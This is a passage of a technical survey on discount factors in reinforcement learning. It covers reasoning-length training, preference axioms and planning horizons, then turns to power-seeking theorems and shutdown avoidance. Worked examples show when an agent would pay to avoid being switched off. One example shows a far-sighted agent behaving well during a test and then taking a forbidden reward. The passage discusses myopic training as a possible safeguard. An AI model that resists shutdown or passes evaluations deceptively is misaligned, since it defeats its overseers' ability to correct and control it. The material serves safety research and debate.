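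Ayoub and colleagues adapt the 2023 bound to this setting, but it can't guide the choice of γ in practice because every possible text is a separate state, which makes the number of states enormous. They instead search for the lowest γ at which the trained model matches the training accuracy of the undiscounted model.

Their training method discounts only part of the reward. If a response contains K reasoning tokens, its reward is

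γ^K × (reward for correctness) + (reward for formatting)

Following an instruction in the prompt, the model marks where its reasoning begins and ends, so the program can count those tokens separately from the final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower when the discount applied to the whole response instead. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

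They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent, regularly updated copy of itself. Without this penalty, a model rewarded for brevity can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Because discounted training produces shorter responses, they sometimes generated more of them so that the discounted and undiscounted versions would learn from a similar number of tokens.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
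|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

On GSM8K and the harder mathematics problem set MATH, responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Each model's results are averages over three training runs, with ten evaluations per run. The researchers reported results for the discount factor γ that gave the shortest responses without reducing training accuracy, so a γ chosen without such a search might do worse.

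The theorem doesn't predict Phi-4's ten-point gain on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. Discounting can't raise the highest accuracy a model can reach, so if the gain isn't due to chance, the undiscounted training must have fallen short of it. The researchers suggest studying whether shorter reasoning helps models generalize to new problems.

They trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K with lower discount factors. Responses became shorter as γ fell, but accuracy also fell when γ was too low.

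## Is the discount factor part of the goal or a setting of the algorithm?

Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by its effect on accuracy and response length, so for them it was a setting of the algorithm. But γ is part of the goal for someone who simply prefers earlier rewards, because they have no separate score to test it against. Both views have formal support. Several papers derive a discount factor from preferences, while others show that an agent can get a better score by planning with a lower γ than the one used to compute the score.

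### From preferences to rewards and discounts

Koopmans derived a discount factor from a ranking of consumption programmes. Researchers in reinforcement learning similarly ask when a reward for each step can reproduce a designer's ranking of everything that might happen to an agent, including gambles between outcomes.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on choices between gambles. The outcomes of these gambles are histories, which are finite sequences of transitions. Each transition t consists of a state, an action and the next state. The conditions give every history a utility u, but they don't require the utility of a long history to be related to the utilities of its parts.

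They therefore add *memorylessness*, which resembles Koopmans' stationarity: what has already happened doesn't affect how the designer ranks gambles over what comes next. By the same argument as in Epstein's model, it follows that

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The number r(t) is a reward. The multiplier m(t) plays the role of a discount factor, but it can differ between transitions, and so far it only has to be positive.

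A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, *additivity*. It implies, for example, that the designer is indifferent between two bets on a fair coin, one that gives t followed by h on heads and nothing on tails, and another that gives t alone on heads and h alone on tails. Equating the expected utilities gives r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) must be 1. Adding up rewards without discounting is therefore a substantive assumption about what the designer wants.

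Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build the discount factor into an axiom. The reward hypothesis is Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. To find out when this is true, they need a way to say that the difference between two histories shrinks by a factor of γ(t) when t comes first. They express it as an indifference between two gambles, for any histories A and B:

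| | With probability 1/(1+γ(t)) | With probability γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | t, then A | B |
| Gamble 2 | t, then B | A |

If γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half, and the designer doesn't care whether t delays the better history or the worse one. If γ(t) is 0.9, the delayed history has a probability of about 0.53 and the other about 0.47, and the higher probability exactly makes up for the delay.

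The formula for utility follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Equating the expected utilities of the two gambles and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any history h in place of A. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so a designer's ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and the new axiom, which the authors call *temporal γ-indifference*. A formalization in the proof checker Lean now accompanies the paper.

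A designer who knows their own utilities can calculate γ(t). Going through t twice is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, provided u(t) isn't zero. If going through t twice is worth 1.9 times as much as going through it once, γ(t) is 0.9.

The same theorem covers most of the criteria in the earlier sections. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, the designer wants a discounted sum. If it is 0 at some transition, nothing after that transition counts, so the episode ends there. If it is 1 everywhere, the designer compares running totals. Bowling and colleagues then prefer one policy to another if, from some point on, its expected total is always at least as large, which is the looser version of the overtaking criterion. This criterion ranks policies first by gain and then by bias. On this account, choosing between discounting and average reward means choosing between goals.

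Some preferences don't fit the formula. Suppose an agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random and can then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. A designer who dislikes variation in the total strongly enough wants the agent to choose 0 after a 1, and 1 after a 0. The best choice then depends on the past, which violates the new axiom. The designer can fix this by including the first reward in the state.

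### A preference that no fixed discount factor fits

These theorems allow the multiplier to vary, while most algorithms use the same γ at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows what a fixed γ excludes.

An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer values staying on the low path forever at 100, the high path at 50 and the middle path at 0. Jumping down to the low path immediately is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, where it takes two jumps. Waiting one step before jumping lowers either value by 10.

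With a fixed γ, each step of waiting lowers a path's value by γ times as much as the step before. The first step lowers it by 10 on both paths, so waiting forever lowers it by 10/(1−γ) on both. The middle path is therefore 10 better than the high path whatever γ is, although the designer considers the high path 50 better. Pitis reproduces the designer's values by using a multiplier of 0.5 per step on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path.

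| Steps of waiting before jumping | High path, designer's value | Middle path, designer's value | High path, γ = 0.9 | Middle path, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 61.3 | 51 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 52.9 |
| Forever | 50 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

The designer's values aren't obviously irrational. They could describe someone who soon gets used to the high path but takes much longer to get used to the middle one.

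They also satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require that policies that lead to the same behavior are equally good, that the designer ranks plans the same way before and after the action that precedes them, and that following a policy for long enough is almost as good as following it forever.

The axioms even allow multipliers above 1. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and each attempt has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2. If the agent keeps trying until it slips and then jumps to the low path, its utility X satisfies

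X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

which gives X = 182.5. The result is finite because the agent's chance of staying up falls faster than the multiplier grows.

Epstein and Richard Meyer ruled out multipliers above 1 because repeating a step with such a multiplier forever could give unlimited utility. Pitis replies that a designer doesn't need to value sequences that can't happen, just as a chess program doesn't need to evaluate the same opening move played forever.

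A designer can build a multiplier below 1 into the transition probabilities instead of discounting. For example, the 0.5 on the high path could become a 50% chance that the walk ends after each step. This gives the right utilities but a false description of the cliff, and it can't work for a multiplier of 1.2, because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Planning with a lower γ than the score uses

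In Tetris, a line cleared late in the game counts as much as one cleared early, so the natural discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) nevertheless got much better results with discounting. Their program estimated the value of a board from a limited set of features. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight steps, it cleared just over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1.

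This couldn't happen if the program calculated exact values, because the best policy at γ = 1 has the highest undiscounted total by definition. But the program's estimates contain errors, and each update passes on the error in the next state's value, multiplied by γ. A lower γ makes the program ignore more of the future but also stops errors from building up.

Petrik and Scherrer argue that a low γ works better in Tetris because rewards are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four squares, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, while estimation errors occur at every step. They consider the standard error bounds too loose to explain the improvement from lowering γ, since at γ = 0.999 the bounds can be a thousand times the true error.

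Scarce data can have the same effect as crude estimates. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study an agent that estimates transition probabilities from experience and then plans as if the estimates were correct. They distinguish the γ used for planning from the γ used for scoring, and explain that a lower planning γ can help because it limits overfitting (fitting the noise in the data).

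Suppose an agent knows the rewards in a problem with ten states and two actions in each, which allows 1,024 policies. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only optimal policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities, and for γ close enough to 1 at least 256 can be. An agent planning with a high γ therefore has many more policies to choose from, and with few observations it may choose one that looks best only because of errors in its estimated transition probabilities.

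They prove a bound on how much this planner can lose compared with the best policy. Let H be the effective horizon used for planning, H* the one used for scoring, and R the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(H* − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of policies that can be optimal at the planning γ, and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. R(H* − H) is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. The rest is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. This second loss grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as data accumulate.

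The bound explains the direction of the effect but is far too conservative to use for setting γ. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the agent must observe each action in each state about 11,000 times before the bound favors a planning γ of 0.9.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, scoring every policy at γ = 0.99. For each problem, they generated 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes. A data set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, so the smallest had 2.5 observations per state-action pair on average. They then planned with each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which did best.

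The best γ for planning stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 on average, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. Random tie-breaking may have pulled these averages towards the middle. But planning at 0.99 also led to relatively large losses when data were scarce, as did planning with a low γ when data were plentiful. No fixed γ was best for every data set size, but choosing γ by testing on held-out data came close to the best fixed choice at each size.

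A limit on computation has a similar effect. In another test, the planner had an accurate model but could simulate only so many possible futures. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead worked best, and that number increased as the limit rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000 simulations.

### A low γ as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does inside a learning algorithm. In temporal-difference learning, the error is r + γV′ − V, where V and V′ are the estimated values of the current and next states. If γₑ is the higher discount factor used for scoring, we can rewrite this error as

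(γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV′ − V − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V ]

This is, apart from scaling, the error for the higher discount factor γₑ plus a term that pulls V towards zero. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the program behaves as if it used 0.99, multiplied every reward by 1.1 and subtracted 0.1V from each error. A penalty on the square of V would produce the same pull. Statisticians call such penalties *regularization* and use them to prevent overfitting.

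The penalty applies only in states the program has visited, and more strongly in those it visits often. This suggests that a lower γ helps less when the data cover the states unevenly, and experiments on small grids confirmed it.

In these experiments, a standard penalty on the size of the program's parameters helped about as much as lowering γ. This is strong evidence that γ was acting as a setting of the algorithm, since a penalty on parameters doesn't depend on any preference about when rewards arrive. On simulated robots, the two methods gave different results, and neither was consistently better.

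In the robot tests, Amit and colleagues limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer and scored the results on undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends these results to programs that learn from a fixed data set and can't collect more. It finds that a lower γ works better when the data set is small or covers the relevant states and actions poorly, and that lowering γ is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. For example, planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 amounts to planning at 0.99 while assuming a 9% chance at each step that the process ends with no further reward, which is a pessimistic assumption if no reward is negative. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports that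 short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state.

### Learning over several horizons

An algorithm can also learn with several discount factors at once. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) represents hyperbolic discounting as a mixture of exponentially discounted value functions, the same idea as in Sozou's argument about unknown risks. For k = 1, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) is the unweighted average of γᵗ over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1.

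Temporal-difference learning can't produce hyperbolically discounted values directly, but a program can use it to learn a separate value function for each of several discount factors and then combine them. The designer may want the hyperbolic weights and use the individual discount factors only to calculate them.

In this approach the weights in the mixture are fixed. Samiei and colleagues let the program learn them, so that it can change its horizon when the task changes. A small network takes the current state as input and outputs a weight for each value function. The program adjusts this network using an undiscounted error.

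They tested the method on three tasks in a row, each worth up to 40 points. The first was the earlier task of collecting rewards in a grid, where effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. The second was reaching a goal while avoiding lava, where horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The third was reaching a jackpot before it disappeared and then collecting smaller rewards, where a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

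The program scored between 36 and 40 after each change of task. It reached the jackpot in all ten runs but collected the remaining rewards less reliably. In the third task of about half the runs, it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone, so its success didn't depend on finding the best single γ.

### Discount factors in practice

The γ in a program often differs from the standard by which its designers judge it:

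| Task | γ used for learning | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.84 to 0.88 (best results) | Total lines cleared |
| Collecting rewards in a grid | 0.938 to 0.969 (best results) | Undiscounted total |
| Simulated robots | 0.99 (common practice) | Undiscounted total per episode |
| Dota 2 | Raised from 0.998 to 0.9997 | Skill at winning games |
| Language-model training | Usually 1 | Quality of the complete response |

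The Dota 2 researchers always wanted their program to win, so for them γ was a setting of the algorithm. Amit and colleagues likewise advise choosing γ by trying several values for each environment and amount of data. They say that 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots, works well in some cases but not others.

In language-model training, an episode is usually a single response, so γ = 1 doesn't indicate concern for the distant future. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, γ(t) is 1 within the response and 0 at its end. A reward thousands of tokens later in the same response counts fully toward the training score, but nothing that happens after the response ends is counted.

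The γ written in a program may not match the objective the program optimizes. To maximize the discounted sum from the start of an episode, a policy-gradient method should discount the rewards that follow each action and multiply the update for step t by γᵗ. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes that most implementations, including widely used open-source ones, leave this factor out. With γ = 0.99, the factor would reduce the update at step 500 to 0.7% of its size, so the program would learn almost nothing about later states. Without the factor, the program discounts the consequences of each action but gives early and late decisions equal importance.

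### What a discount factor reveals about a goal

Optimal behavior alone can't reveal γ. Pitis proves that, for preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, one can choose any fixed γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 and find rewards that make the same policy optimal. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and U*(s′) the best achievable utility from the next state s′. The required reward is

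R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)]

This makes the discounted value of each action equal to U*(s,a), whatever γ is. In take-or-invest with γ = 0.99, investing is worth 183 and taking is worth 100. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to future rewards, but it will also invest if it receives 183 immediately for investing and 100 for taking, because those rewards already include the future consequences.

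A designer can also move discounting from the algorithm into the reward. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to send the agent rewards that are already discounted, which the agent then adds up. The reward that shrank with each token of reasoning worked in a similar way. A program can therefore have γ = 1 and still pursue a discounted goal.

Pitis's equivalence guarantees the right choice only for an agent that behaves optimally. In the cliff example, rewards constructed for γ = 0.9 lead a fully competent agent to the low path, as the designer wants. But an agent that has learned to jump down only once, not twice, values staying on the high path at −30 and jumping to the middle path at −20. It therefore jumps, even though the designer values staying at 50 and jumping at −2.

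To infer a goal from γ, one therefore needs to know what the rewards include, where episodes end and how the designers judge the result. It also helps to ask what would make the designers change γ. If they would raise it after collecting more data or building a more accurate model, it is a setting of the algorithm. If γ is a robot's chance of surviving each step, they have reason to raise it when the robot becomes more reliable, but not when they collect more training data.

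## Does a longer horizon give an agent more reason to seek power?

Suppose γ is part of an agent's goal, so the agent cares less about later rewards. Acquiring money, computing power or allies usually requires a sacrifice now and brings rewards later, and an agent that stops running collects no further rewards. An agent with a high γ therefore seems to have more reason than one with a low γ to gather resources and keep itself running. This is a version of the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful.

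### What continued operation is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and someone is about to switch it off. It can prevent this by paying a cost c now, and will then earn 1 at every later step. Those later rewards are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

so the agent should pay if γ/(1−γ) is greater than c. If c is 10, γ must be above 10/11, or about 0.909.

A lasting risk of shutdown makes the horizon matter even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that people switch the agent off for good, and the agent can remove this risk by giving up some reward once.

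| Discount factor γ | Most it would pay to prevent a certain shutdown now | Most it would pay to remove a 1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 909 |

Suppose an agent earns the same reward at every step. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reward it would give up now to avoid certain shutdown after the current step by 11, and the reward it would give up to remove a 1% risk of shutdown at each step by 60. At γ = 0.9 the agent has little reason to care about the 1% risk, because it can expect to run for about 100 steps anyway and gives almost no weight to anything later.

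A low γ doesn't always make an agent indifferent to survival, because large rewards can outweigh discounting. If an agent can give up a reward of c now to stay on and earn R at every later step, it should do so whenever γ is above c/(c+R). With R = 100 and c = 10, that threshold is only about 0.09. If staying on requires no sacrifice, any γ above 0 is enough. Discounting restrains the agent more when the benefit comes late. Designers can also restrain it by limiting the rewards. If no reward exceeds 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 should never give up more than 9 now for any future.

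### How the theorems define power

This calculation assumes that the agent earns more while it is running. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, asked how often that is true if we don't know the agent's rewards. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

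Here the reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and V*(s) is the best discounted value the agent can achieve from s under R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of its current state. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, so power doesn't grow just because the horizon is longer.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent can choose between two states and remain in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of the two states' rewards. Both figures are the same for every γ.

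Power can even fall as γ rises. Suppose the agent can stay in its present state or visit a second one, but must return from the second state immediately. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from about 0.67 for γ near 0 to 0.58 for γ near 1. When γ is small, power depends mainly on the next step, when the agent can choose either state. As γ rises, later steps matter more, and the agent can use the second state only every other step.

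A longer horizon also makes reversible moves less important. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' powers differ by at most 1−γ. This bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. For a far-sighted agent, the large differences in power come from moves that are slow or impossible to undo, such as shutdown.

### What "most reward functions" means

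Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, so their theorems don't require random rewards. An action *tends* to be optimal if at least as many of these reassignments favor it as favor the alternative.

Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms that it can't leave. The right room has the same layout as the left room, plus one extra option. For any rewards that make the left room better, we can swap the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. The right room now offers everything that the left room did, so it is better. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so each reward assignment that favors the left room is paired with a different one that favors the right. At least as many assignments therefore favor the right room as the left.

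This result holds for every γ, but at γ = 0 the rooms can tie. The agent then considers only the reward just inside each door, so equally many assignments favor each room.

The proof requires the rooms to match step by step, and shutdown usually doesn't match its alternatives this way. An agent can often shut down immediately but may have to pass through several other states to reach something better. For such cases, Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem about average reward, which doesn't depend on the rewards along the way. It implies that average-optimal policies tend to avoid any single state that the agent can never leave, as long as the agent could remain somewhere else. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game. Staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

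"Most" here means at least half, which is a weak guarantee. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the guarantee to at least three quarters in a small example with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can remain. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives. The paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

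### How the tendency depends on γ

Neither theorem states how quickly the tendency grows with γ, but we can calculate it in a simple case. An agent can shut down and remain in that state forever, or walk down a corridor, choose one of nine final states and remain there. The rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. If the corridor has d states, the probability that walking on is better is

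1/2 + 0.4γᵈ

| Discount factor γ | Corridor of 1 state | Corridor of 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 50.2% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 88% |

As γ approaches 1, only the final states matter, and the shutdown state is the best of the ten 10% of the time. At a low γ, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only if its other options are close. A longer horizon therefore strengthens the tendency to avoid shutdown in this example, but once the horizon is much longer than the corridor, extending it further makes almost no difference.

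Going to the state with more power can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In another example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go to a state that leads to three final states or take a shortcut to a state that leads to only two of them. The first state has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the shortcut is better for two thirds of random reward functions, because the longer route is worthwhile only if the best final state is the one the shortcut doesn't lead to.

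### Why a γ close to 1 needs its own theorem

A result about average reward doesn't automatically apply to Blackwell-optimal policies, which are the best ones for γ close to 1, because Blackwell optimality also depends on one-time gains and losses.

Suppose there are six states: a starting state, a shutdown state, two corridor states, and two final states that the corridor leads to. Every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has 0. If the 0 is in the corridor, walking on loses a reward of 1 once, so shutting down is better for every γ below 1. If the 0 is in the shutdown state, walking on is better. If it is anywhere else, the two are equally good. Two of the six arrangements therefore favor shutdown and one favors walking on. Under average reward, the one-time loss in the corridor doesn't count, so one arrangement favors walking on and the other five are ties.

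*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) identifies this gap in the earlier theorem and proves that it rarely matters. The two criteria can disagree only if different long-run outcomes have exactly the same average reward, which almost never happens when rewards can be any real numbers. If we change the rewards in the example slightly so that no two are equal, the long-run outcome with the higher average reward is optimal for γ close enough to 1. The smaller the differences between rewards, the closer to 1 γ must be.

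### Should governments ban long-term planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base a policy proposal on the risks of agents that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. If people train such an agent to maximize its reward and may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from control if it can. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents" in general.

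They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. A long horizon gives an agent a reason to behave well while people are watching. Suppose an agent can either take a forbidden reward of 1 during a test, after which its designers switch it off, or earn nothing for the 1,000 steps of the test and then collect 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.004, so the agent takes the reward and the designers discover the problem. With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth about 368, so the agent waits and passes the test.

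Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls.

Regulators would need a way to recognize these agents, and the γ in a program's code is a poor guide because, as Pitis showed, suitable rewards can make an agent with γ = 0 choose the same actions as a far-sighted one. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own, because the computation used to build a system is an insufficient measure of its risk. Regulators can observe such sequences more easily than a discount factor, though a long sequence doesn't prove that the agent plans far ahead.

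### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't support fears that AI will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that their conclusion depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine final states elsewhere, the best of the 99 is in Dreamland about 91% of the time, so by the same counting argument most reward functions favor a kind of shutdown.

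A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are essentially the same and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument, since the number of states no longer matters. The calculation of what continued operation is worth doesn't count states, so this objection doesn't apply to it. However, it assumes that the agent would get more reward by continuing to run, which is what the theorems were supposed to establish.

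Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by reassigning its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to become one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

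Thorstad's remaining objection concerns how much power an agent would seek. An agent that prefers to keep its options open may still be unwilling to harm people to do so. He cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

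*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth, and that it is more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that the horizon matters less when an agent has no such chance.

The theorems also assume optimal behavior, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis extends some of the results to policies that are slightly worse than optimal, but he says the permitted error may be too small to matter in practice. An agent also gains little practical power from a state with many options if it never discovers how to use them.

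In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it learns one of the many goals that can be consistent with the behavior rewarded in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this result but calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It adds that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies don't have reward as their goal. If he is right, the agent's own discount factor may differ from the γ used in training.

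### Steps and seconds

Both the theorems and the cost calculation apply γ once per step. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 100 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and almost three years for one that acts once a day. At γ = 0.9997, the Dota 2 program weighted a reward one hour away by only about 0.0003.

Shortening an agent's time step without adjusting γ can change whether it should give up reward to survive. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per second and can give up 10 now to keep running. With γ = 0.95 and one step per second, its later rewards are worth 19, so it should make the trade. If it acts ten times a second with the same γ, it receives 0.1 per step and its later rewards are worth only 1.9, so it should not. To keep its original preferences over clock time, its designers would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

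A horizon that is short in seconds therefore gives some reassurance about plans that depend on slow events, such as building a factory. It gives less protection against plans that a fast agent can carry out within seconds, such as copying itself to another computer. If each step is a long task, a horizon of ten steps could cover months.

### Short horizons and recklessness

Shortening an agent's horizon reduces how much reward it would give up to survive, but may also make it reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a limited budget that rewards increase and losses reduce. If the budget reaches zero, the process ends, and the agent doesn't bear any loss beyond what it had left.

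In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. But an agent with $1 can lose only $1, which makes the gold coin attractive if few rounds remain. The table shows how much money the agent can expect to finish with if it plays optimally after the first round.

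| Rounds in the game | Gold coin first | Silver coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10 | $11 |

In the longer game, an agent that lost the first toss would also lose nine rounds of safe income. Discounting has a similar effect. In an endless game, if γ/(1−γ) is above 7, or γ is above 0.875, always choosing silver is better than tossing the gold coin once and choosing silver from then on. The same quantity, γ/(1−γ), determines how much reward an agent would give up to keep running, so a designer who lowers γ to make an agent care less about survival also gives it less reason to be careful.

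Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with small budgets tend to take risks when little time remains and to protect their survival when the horizon is long. With a large enough budget, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In a small test, the researchers gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold if the prompt allowed them to reason at length but silver if it told them to reason briefly, and the other two models chose silver. The researchers don't treat these results as statistical evidence.

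The danger is greatest when someone else bears the loss that exceeds the agent's budget. Suppose an AI assistant is giving its last answer to a user, and its budget is the user's satisfaction, which stands at 10. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. The user would be better off with the moderate answer. But the assistant can lose at most 10, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to it and the extremely detailed one is worth 9.

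A larger penalty wouldn't help, because an assistant that can lose only 10 has no reason to distinguish a loss of 100 from a loss of 1,000. The designers could instead raise the reward for a safe alternative, asking the user for more detail, from its guaranteed 1 to more than 9. The assistant would then ask.

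## Does training on a short horizon produce a short-sighted agent?

The calculations about shutdown and risk apply γ to the agent's own choices. A designer directly controls a different γ, the one in the training algorithm, which determines how much later rewards affect whether an action is reinforced. Setting it to 0 is one form of *myopic training*, which gives no credit for effects beyond a short horizon. A *myopic agent* doesn't care about such effects. Myopic training can fail to produce one for several reasons.

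### Four horizons

Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by scoring each edit immediately. At least four lengths of time could be called the assistant's horizon.

| Horizon | What it measures | Possible value for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | How far ahead an action's effects can count in training | One edit |
| Planning | How far ahead the agent can predict and arrange events | A six-month project |
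| Goal | How far ahead the outcomes it cares about lie | Anything from the current edit to the program's success years later |
| Task | The length of task it can finish | 200 edits |

These horizons can differ widely. A consultant can plan another firm's next decade without caring how it turns out. A cook can complete a long recipe by doing only what the current line requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that language models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

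An agent will give up reward now to avoid a later shutdown only if its planning horizon is long enough to foresee the shutdown and its goal horizon is long enough for it to care about what it would lose. The designer sets only the credit horizon directly.

### The case for myopic training

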